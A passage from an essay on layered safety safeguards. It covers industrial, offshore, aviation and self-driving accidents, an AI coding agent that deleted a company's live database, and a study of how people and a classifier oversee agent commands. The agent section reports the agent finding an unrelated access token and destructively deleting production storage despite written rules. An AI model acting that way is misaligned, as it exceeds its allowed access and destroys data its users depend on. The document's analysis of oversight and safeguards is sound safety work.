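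Their mistake went back to TAV's older design, in which the lever sat in a notch and the padlock was little more than an extra precaution. In 1996 TAV simplified the mechanism and left out the notch, so only the padlock held the lever in place. The instructions told users to lock the lever again after a test, but still described the padlock as a security measure, although its role had changed.

The switch could also pass its test and be useless afterwards, as the Health and Safety Executive's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010) warns. The formula given earlier for hidden faults, $\lambda T/2$, assumes that a test finds any fault and leaves the layer working. At Buncefield the test itself could disable the layer, so testing more often would not have made it safer.

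By the time of the accident, the site relied more on the switches because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switches were so often out of action. A neighbouring tank had run for at least nine months without a working switch. Supervisors had brought in an alarm clock, partly to remind them when a tank should be nearly full. Macleod (2025), in *Buncefield*, calls the clock "a cry for help". It was little help with Tank 912, because supervisors needed to know the flow rate for it to be useful. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in its pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told them.

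Five companies were convicted or pleaded guilty, and St Albans Crown Court sentenced them in July 2010.

| Company | Part in the accident | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Ran the site from day to day | £2.6 million |
| Hertfordshire Oil Storage | Legal operator of the site | £1.45 million |
| British Pipeline Agency | Ran a neighbouring tank farm, where a retaining wall leaked | £300,000 |
| Motherwell Control Systems | Supplied the switch and maintained the gauge | £1,000 |
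| TAV Engineering | Designed and made the switch | £1,000 |

The court also ordered the defendants to pay about £4.1 million in costs. Motherwell was already in voluntary liquidation, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Health and safety breaches lead to explosion* (2010), which probably explains its token fine. TAV's fine was just as small, although the regulators wrote that the company knew its switches went to high-hazard sites but didn't review the design change rigorously, ask what this switch was for or tell users that the padlock had become critical. After the accident TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the level position.

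### Deepwater Horizon: the last barrier in the well

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves and rams on the seabed that can close off an oil well. Some rams seal the space around the drill pipe. The blind shear rams, the last resort, cut through the pipe and seal the whole bore. Cameron International made the preventer for the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that Transocean owned and was using to drill the Macondo well for BP. The well blew out on 20 April 2010. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

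The Macondo well had other layers of protection besides its blowout preventer. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out, the weight of the drilling mud held them down, and the crew ran pressure tests and watched for signs of a leak. But BP and Transocean staff misread a test, believed the cement had sealed the well, and began removing the upper part of the mud. The preventer was then the only physical barrier that could have contained the well, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014).

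The crew could operate it from the rig, but the explosions destroyed the cables. For that situation the preventer had an automatic "deadman" function, which was meant to close the shear rams if power, communication and hydraulic supply were all lost. Two control pods could each trigger it independently. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) concludes that both pods failed:

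- The blue pod's battery was too weak to open a valve. Transocean had not changed it since November 2007, although its own policy and Cameron's advice were to change it after a year.
- The yellow pod's valve had one of its two coils wired backwards, so the coils pulled against each other. The standard test would have revealed this, but the court saw no evidence that anyone had performed it properly.

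Transocean's senior subsea supervisor said nobody had tested the deadman function for eight years. The rams first moved on 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered them by another route. By then the pipe lay against the side of the bore, partly beyond the reach of the blades, and the rams couldn't close fully.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014) reaches a different conclusion. It describes a second fault in the yellow pod, a flat battery that disabled one of the opposing coils and so allowed the other to open the valve. On this account, the two faults cancelled each other out, and the rams probably did close on the night of the accident. They failed because the pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe had buckled it, so the blades punctured the pipe instead of cutting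 it cleanly.

According to both accounts, the preventer was in worse condition than anyone on the rig knew. The Board found that regular tests covered the parts needed for everyday drilling but did not check for hidden faults in the emergency systems. It also found that the rams couldn't reliably cut the thicker pipe used for most of the drilling, even if the pipe was perfectly centred. For much of that time, the preventer was therefore a weaker last resort than the plan implied, even with working batteries.

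### Why TAV was convicted and Cameron was not

Cameron's product was part of a far deadlier accident than TAV's, but Cameron did better in court. In April 2013, partway through the trial, Judge Carl Barbier dismissed all the remaining claims against it. According to the Associated Press' *Cameron Dismissed From Trial Over Gulf Oil Spill*, he said he had heard no evidence to support the negligence claims. The *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update* records that he later put 67 per cent of the fault on BP and 30 per cent on Transocean. The remaining 3 per cent went to Halliburton, which had supplied the cement.

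Cameron and TAV differed most clearly in what they had told their customers. Cameron recommended yearly battery changes and provided a test procedure that would have exposed the miswired valve. In February 2010, two months before the blowout, it warned Transocean that batteries in a spare pod had run down in less than a year. Transocean's staff circulated Cameron's bulletin on battery changes, discovered that the blue pod's batteries dated from 2007 and tried to check their charge, but couldn't do so with the pod on the well. The court found no evidence that they did anything more. At Buncefield, nobody at the site or at Motherwell appears to have known what the padlock was for. The regulators thought that Motherwell should have known better, but also that it should have been able to rely on TAV to explain.

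Both designs could have been safer. TAV's switch had a dangerous position that served no purpose on Tank 912, and a pin was enough to remove the danger. The claimants in the American case pointed to rams with two V-shaped blades, which Cameron also sold, but did not show that these would have sealed the well. Cameron also had a newer control system with rechargeable batteries and a battery monitor, which it used in 23 of the 29 systems it built in its 2008 cycle. The court said Transocean could have installed the newer system, but did not treat this as proof that the older one was defective.

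TAV and Cameron also faced different legal tests. TAV was charged under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, a criminal law that requires a business to protect the public from risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Prosecutors have to prove that the business exposed people to a risk, but not that this caused the accident. The business then has to show that it did what was reasonably practicable. Anyone suing Cameron had to prove a defect or negligence, and that it caused the loss. A supplier in Cameron's position might be harder to defend under the British test, and TAV might have had more room to dispute causation in a civil case.

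Before it won in court, Cameron had settled with BP for $250 million in December 2011. In return, BP agreed to cover most pollution claims that others might bring against Cameron. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order & Reasons* (2014), insurers contributed $200 million. Cameron paid the other $50 million itself because one insurer refused, and the court later held that the insurer owed it that sum. Although Cameron was never found at fault, it and its insurers paid far more than the convicted supplier was fined.

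Cameron may also have been lucky with the timing, because the Safety Board published its findings in June 2014, more than a year after the trial of these issues had ended. The court's reasoning depends on its finding that working pods would have closed the rams while the pipe was still centred. If the Board is right, the rams did close that night, and a fresh battery wouldn't have saved the well. The decisive weakness would then be the rams' inability to cope with a buckled pipe, which is a limit of the product rather than its maintenance. Cameron could still have answered that the industry didn't know about this kind of buckling, as the Board says.

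### The 737 MAX: one sensor and an assumption about pilots

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled near a stall, and added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. If a sensor near the nose measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

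An earlier version of MCAS needed two kinds of evidence before it acted, one of which was a high g-force, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, it dropped the g-force condition there and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The design included other defences against a false reading. An alert was supposed to warn pilots if the two sensors disagreed, but it didn't work on most aircraft because the software had wrongly linked it to an optional display. The safety assessment therefore relied mainly on the pilots, who could counter the movement and switch off the motor that drove the tail. Boeing assumed they would react within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee,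 *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had to deal with a system they had never heard of. The same false reading set off a stall warning and made the instruments show conflicting speeds and altitudes. The pilots were the backup for a sensor fault that also confused them, so this was a common-cause failure. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from the bulletins after the first crash and switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand.

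In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. The deception affected what the agency required in manuals and training. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. The criminal case was therefore about how Boeing had described the system, not its decision to use one sensor. A jury acquitted the only individual prosecutors charged, and a judge dismissed the case against the company in November 2025, after a further agreement with the government. In the families' civil cases over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing accepted liability and agreed not to blame the pilots or its suppliers, so the courts did not have to decide how to divide fault between the layers.

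Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

### An AI agent with a key to everything

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command, which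 completed the deletion in nine seconds.

Crane believed that several safeguards protected against such an accident. The project had written rules against destructive actions, and Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop them. The test copy was separate from the live system. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web addresses, and Railway kept backups.

The rules were text that the model was supposed to follow, but nothing enforced them, so in the terms used earlier they had no authority over the agent. Their coverage was also doubtful, because the rule that the agent later quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, and doesn't mention a hosting company's storage. The agent's explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is better evidence of which rules were in its instructions than of why it acted, because a language model can give a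 plausible explanation of an earlier action even when that explanation is wrong.

The token was therefore the only real barrier, and it authorised any operation. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab points out that the company offered narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that its token page didn't make the choice obvious. Crane complains that tokens couldn't be limited by type of operation, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description of the ordinary tokens contradicts this. Railway also had a better safeguard, but it covered only volumes deleted through the website, the route people normally took, where they had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect at once.

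The accounts differ most on the backups. Crane wrote that they were stored on the same volume and vanished with it, leaving him with a copy that was three months old. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. In ABC News' *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), both Crane and Railway's chief executive say that the data was recovered within 30 minutes once they were in contact. Before that, Railway had been unable for more than 30 hours to tell Crane whether recovery was possible, while car rental customers were arriving for bookings that no longer showed up in the system. The last layer worked, but the customer didn't know about it and couldn't use it.

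Crane contacted lawyers, but the published accounts don't mention a lawsuit. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. The delay protects against this kind of deletion regardless of the agent's instructions, and would have been enough to prevent the episode.

### How the reliance became dangerous

A safety layer that has failed unnoticed looks much like one that nobody has needed yet. Tests should reveal the difference, but in these cases they often checked the wrong thing. At Buncefield, operating the test lever checked the switch's electrical contact but could leave the switch disabled. On the Deepwater Horizon, routine tests covered the functions the crew used every day. A useful test has to reproduce the conditions of a real demand, such as a complete loss of power to the blowout preventer, and end with a check that the layer is ready for the next demand.

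Safety layers that failed together mostly did so for ordinary reasons. At Buncefield, three alarms relied on the same gauge, so none of them could warn supervisors of a full tank if the gauge stuck. A fourth alarm on the same gauge wouldn't have helped. The two pods on the blowout preventer were separate pieces of equipment, but the same company maintained both. The delivery robot's shared brakes pose the same problem.

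Earlier layers decayed for different reasons, and trust in the last one was not always the cause. AECL probably removed interlocks because it trusted the software, but at Buncefield, according to Macleod, the staff had no confidence in the switches. Fuel throughput had risen fourfold since the site's early years, some supervisors worked 84 hours in a week, and they relied on the alarms because they had little else. A site can depend heavily on a layer that its workers distrust, so asking them whether they trust a safeguard won't necessarily reveal how much the site depends on it.

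The people who depended on the layer usually lacked knowledge that another company had. TAV had designed the lever, Boeing knew what MCAS could do, and Railway had documented that wiping a volume deleted its backups. Transocean is the exception, because it had the right information about its batteries and didn't act on it. Better instructions from a supplier can fix a lack of knowledge but not a failure to act on it, which largely explains why TAV and Cameron were treated differently.

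### Are disasters a biased sample?

All five cases were selected because something went badly wrong, so they can show how layers fail but not how often. When a tank stops filling as it should, nobody writes a long report about it. If last-resort systems prevented a thousand accidents for every one like Buncefield, that would be a reason to rely on them more.

A count of accidents leaves out the times a safeguard worked and the failures that did no harm, but these cases include some of both. The Therac-20's fuses blew and nobody was hurt. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same sensor fault, and a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the tail motor and landed safely. Other sites had TAV's switches without the padlock, but nothing had happened there because their tanks had never overfilled.

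There are much better numbers on automatic emergency braking in cars, a last resort with millions of users. The system brakes if the driver is about to hit something and hasn't reacted. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with the US government, compared crash records for cars with and without it. The results, published in January 2025, showed that the system cut crashes into the back of another vehicle by 46 per cent for cars from the model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent for those from 2021 to 2023.

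This is strong evidence that a last-resort layer can be well worth having. It also counts against the idea that such a layer always makes people careless enough to cancel its benefit. The figures come from ordinary drivers on real roads, so they already include any extra risks that people took because they had the system. (Drivers who buy newer or better-equipped cars may differ in other ways, which the researchers tried to correct for.)

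But automatic braking still fails to prevent the other half of crashes, so as a layer in the earlier calculations it would have a probability of failure on demand of roughly 0.5. Even the lowest safety integrity level requires 0.1 or better. Automatic braking can therefore save many lives as a backup to an attentive driver, but it is far too unreliable to replace one. The comparison is a little unfair, because braking often makes a crash less severe without preventing it. Still, if drivers relied on the system so much that they caused twice as many dangerous situations, the reduction in crashes would disappear.

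The effect also varies widely between hazards. In the same American study, the version that detects pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only about 9 per cent. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no reduction on unlit roads at night.

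## What happens when a person is the final safeguard?

In a self-driving test car, software drives and a person sits behind the wheel in case it makes a mistake, the reverse of automatic braking, which backs up a driver. Designers have good reasons for putting a person last. Nobody can program a machine for every situation, and people can often make sense of a new one. They can also tell a real emergency from a false alarm, which matters if the machine would otherwise brake hard on a busy road for a plastic bag. A less admirable reason is that a human backup lets a company put an unfinished system on the road.

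The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to step in, and act, all before the harm occurs. Deciding is harder for someone supervising an automated car than for an ordinary driver, who brakes on seeing a hazard. The supervisor also has to judge whether the car is about to respond, and waiting to find out leaves less time to brake.

### How well do people watch?

People are poor at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the research on this for its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Researchers have found "automation complacency", or paying too little attention to an automated system, in air traffic control and simulated industrial plants, among other settings. People are also worse at detecting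 failures when they are rare.

A person's probability of failure on demand depends on how often demands arise, which complicates the multiplication used earlier. Suppose a supervisor misses 1 in 10 of a car's errors when the car makes one a week, but half of them when it makes one every ten weeks. Cutting the car's errors tenfold then only halves the number of accidents.

An experiment with software measured a similar decline. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code normally asked users for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a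 clearly dangerous command, which didn't run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. As a layer of defence, the testers had a probability of failure on demand of 0.86, compared with the 0.1 that HSE considers typical for an operator in a well-designed control system.

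An automatic classifier, which Anthropic has now made the default in place of most of these requests, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Putting one of these testers behind the classifier would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110, adding little protection as a second layer.

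The testers had no project of their own to lose, and those who got through 50 requests may already have been people who click quickly. Anthropic also published the study to justify a change to its product. Still, real users would have to catch such commands almost four times as often as the testers did to catch even half of them.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system was travelling through Tempe at about 45 miles (72 kilometres) an hour. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, pushing a bicycle. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera.

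| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner detects an unknown object, which the system assumes is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, and then expects it to stay in the next lane |
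| 1.5 | The system sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The system recognises a bicycle in its path. It is too late to steer around it, and a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

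The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software couldn't predict her path. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed this way, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than the system allowed, the system delayed braking while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but it didn't alert the operator to the delay. If it was then too late to avoid the collision, the system would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

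Removing the delay alone would not have reduced the impact speed much, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking under that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the speed to between 30 and 35 miles an hour. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 miles an hour.

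The car had a better safeguard, Volvo's emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had switched it off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, so the two could run together.

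Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had two operators in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, gave both jobs to one operator and used the freed staff to run more cars. That operator's job now included looking away from the road from time to time.

Each change had a technical or practical explanation, but together they left Vasquez as the only protection against a hazard that Uber knew about and its software handled badly.

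### Could an attentive operator have stopped?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The four-second figure assumes that the operator saw Herzberg as soon as the radar detected her, and the two-second figure assumes that Herzberg came into view when the car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact. The two-second figure seems low, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact, although a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. A calculation based on distance gives the operator about 2.6 seconds after the bend to start braking.

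According to the Serve Robotics figures quoted earlier, a focused person usually responds to a signal in less than a second. But in Tempe there was no signal until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber also expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, so even an attentive operator might have spent part of those seconds waiting for the car to brake. Earlier in the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. She had no reason to hurry during that routine handover, but a response that slow after the bend would have come too late to stop the car before impact.

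Vasquez was inattentive. She looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her a performance award a few months earlier.

A camera recorded every Uber operator, so managers could have checked how often operators broke the phone policy, but they seldom looked at the videos unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the policy between April 2017 and February 2018. That was a small share of the workforce, which included 254 operators at the Tempe centre and others elsewhere, but with so few checks it strongly suggested that the problem was common.

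### What happened in law

Uber settled with Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms eleven days after the crash (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). Because that claim was settled, no court had to decide how to divide liability for the loss between Uber and its operator.

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the decision on charges to another county. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney (Polk, 2019) found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable but gave no reasons. She sent the case back for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see, because the video of the collision was probably misleading. The NTSB's investigators found that the road was considerably better lit than it looks in the video.

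Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the judge that Uber shared the blame, because an accident was bound to happen eventually with only one person in the car. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. In fact, she also had to enter notes on the tablet.

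What she was looking at remained in dispute. She told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, but its data show no activity just before the crash. Her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on a company phone and that the show was playing on her own phone, on the passenger seat. If so, she was still not watching the road, but the distraction came partly from her job.

The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and neglect of complacency as contributing factors. This is not a ranking of legal fault. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and American law bars its reports from evidence in suits for damages. (In a later case about Tesla's Autopilot, which belongs with the American law below, a jury did divide fault between a driver and the manufacturer.)

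### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that this case fits a pattern in which the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure, even though engineers, managers and software share control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed it.

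One of Elish's main examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid and the warning started again. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish argues that automation had made that confusion more likely, because pilots who mostly monitor lose practice at flying and then have to take over when flying is most difficult.

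Elish doesn't think every automated system has a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25's operators had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. She also limits her argument to how the public sees blame and doesn't offer a theory of legal liability.

The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument only in part. Vasquez had more control than the Air France pilots, because she could see the road and pressing the brake pedal once would have been enough. Watching television in a test car was a serious failure. But she had no control over whether Volvo's braking was on, whether a second person sat beside her or whether anyone checked the videos, and these decisions made her failure much more likely to kill someone. The strongest support for Elish's argument is that prosecutors charged only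 the person with the least influence over the design. Elish wrote before Vasquez's plea, but noted that within days of the crash the police chief had suggested Uber was probably not at fault.

### The case for supervisors

People who defend human supervision can reply that the crash shows Uber managed its operators badly, not that supervisors are useless. Their best evidence is the finding that an attentive person could have prevented the crash. The fleet's record also provides some indirect evidence. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Yet none of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months involved hitting a pedestrian. Operators may have prevented some collisions of this kind, although the software could handle some of these pedestrians by itself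 and others no doubt kept out of the way.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in that seat. These changes address the right problems, though the NTSB said only that they had begun to address them. Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, so a clean record there would be weak evidence of how well the operators performed.

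In Anthropic's figures, users who approved 97 per cent of single commands rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so the rejection rate doesn't measure safety. But it does suggest that people exercise judgement when the decision is substantial and requests for approval are infrequent.

### Robotaxis and remote staff in 2026

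All of Tesla's robotaxis in California still have safety drivers behind the wheel, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* (2026). The article also notes that a car's record with a safety driver doesn't necessarily predict its record without one. The record with a driver measures the driver and the automated system together, so a company that removes the driver needs separate evidence for the system alone.

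Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote staff on duty at a time, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour a remote worker is on duty, so the staff can't be watching for a pedestrian whom a car has missed. They advise the cars, which can reject their suggestions (Interaksyon, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Some American staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour, but the company told Congress that they had done so only in training (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). The final safeguard against collisions is therefore in the car, and the remote staff handle slower problems, such as a blocked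 lane.

Tesla also lets remote staff drive its cars. Playtech's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce* (2026), a Romanian report based on American crash data, counts five collisions while a remote human was in control. Nobody was hurt, and the report gives speeds for four of the collisions, all under 15 kilometres an hour. Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff take over, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. The collisions do show that taking over can create new danger, because a remote driver depends on camera angles and a data link and can't feel the car move.

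US Senator Edward Markey investigated seven companies' remote operations and reported in March 2026 that their safety practices were inconsistent. Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that a car with nobody on board needs far stricter remote safeguards than one with a human backup. That is reasonable for the work remote staff do, such as giving advice that a car may follow, but even the strictest rules for them would not replace a person in the car who can brake.

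A proposal in Minneapolis would bring back the human safeguard by requiring a licensed driver within immediate reach of the controls. Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* describes its main purpose as protecting jobs, and Waymo calls it a de facto ban. The safety benefit of adding a driver would probably be uneven. A driver could help at a police scene or with a stopped school bus, where there is time to think. To prevent a sudden collision, the same driver would have to stay alert for months in a car that rarely needs help.

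### When a person counts as a layer

A company may fairly count a person as a layer against a particular danger if the person can see it, has the authority and the means to stop it, and has enough time. The company should measure that time from when the person could first tell that the machine was failing, and compare it with how long slow or tired staff take to respond, not the best staff. If a machine's assessment is uncertain, it should alert the person early. Uber's system detected an emergency one second before it alerted anyone.

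The company also has to keep the person attentive and check that it has succeeded. This means short shifts, no competing tasks, and monitoring, with somebody acting on the findings the same day. A rule against phones is not enough, as Uber's own records showed. The system's name also matters, because it can encourage people to relax.

The credit should then come from tests. A company can plant faults during ordinary work, as Anthropic did, and do so late in a shift as well as early. By the rule given earlier, catching 30 planted faults in a row supports a failure probability of 1 in 10. To test the 1 in 10 assumed for the remote supervisor, the builder of the delivery robot could close a pavement, stage the example of the man who kneels to tie his shoe, and see whether the supervisor notices that the robot isn't slowing down. If supervisors often miss him, the builder has to use the worse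 figure in the safety case and add another layer.

It is fair to blame a supervisor who had the time, the information and a manageable job but neglected it. If the company never provided those things, it had no good reason to rely on the supervisor as a safeguard, and it should be held responsible for the gap in its defences.

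## How does the description of a safeguard change what people do?

How closely a supervisor watches a machine depends partly on how good they think it is. People form that opinion from experience and from what others tell them, but they learn very little about a safety component from experience. If a delivery robot's stop unit is needed twice a year and fails 1 time in 100, someone watching one robot would wait about 50 years on average to see a failure, and someone watching twenty would wait about two and a half. Until then, the unit looks the same as one that never fails, so the supervisor has to rely on the description.

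### Calibrated trust

The usual framework comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that follows from that attitude. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

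People who trust a machine too much don't step in when they should. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. People who trust a machine too little ignore it, override it or switch it off, which researchers call disuse. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

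Trust is difficult to calibrate because no machine is equally good at everything. A supervisor may rightly believe that the robot hardly ever hits anyone and still not know that the stop unit doesn't detect what is behind it. Trust should also fall when the pavement ices over and recover when it thaws. The terms "final safeguard" and "backup" convey this poorly because each implies a single level of reliability for every hazard and all weather.

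Reliance also depends on workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill, as well as on trust. The staff at Buncefield depended on switches they did not trust. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53 per cent of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 19 per cent. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and a good reason to be careful with studies that only ask people what they think.

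### Who hears the description

On this account, calling a component the final safeguard risks over-reliance, and calling it only a backup risks disuse. The second mistake can be worse. Suppose the supervisor believes the stop unit always works, relaxes, and misses the kneeling man half the time instead of 1 time in 10. If the two layers otherwise fail independently, collisions rise from 0.002 to 0.01 a year. Now suppose instead that the supervisor stays alert, but the company thinks of the unit as only a backup and lets the robot drive with a broken one for a month each year. The unit then fails on about 9 per cent of demands, and collisions rise to about 0.018 a year.

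So far this treats the user as one person, but several people hear the description, and they have different jobs.

| Who hears it | "Final safeguard" may lead them to | "Only a backup" may lead them to |
|---|---|---|
| Remote supervisor | Watch less closely | Watch more closely, or dismiss the unit's stops as false alarms |
| Maintenance technician | Repair the unit first | Leave a fault until the next service |
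| Planner's developers | Let the planner pass closer to people | Keep more distance, or assume that some other layer will cope |
| Fleet manager | Employ fewer supervisors | Keep robots running while the unit is broken |

The table's entries are guesses, but they show how the same words could improve one person's behaviour and worsen another's. The last entry, at least, matches a real case, in which European airliners could fly for days with a broken collision-avoidance system. The problem with "backup" was different for the pilots over Überlingen, because the word left unclear whom they should obey.

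### What drivers infer from a name

The best-known evidence on wording concerns the names of driver-assistance systems. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Interviewers asked what it would be safe to do while using a system that steers and controls speed but still needs the driver's supervision. Each driver heard the names of two of five such systems, chosen at random, without the manufacturers' names.

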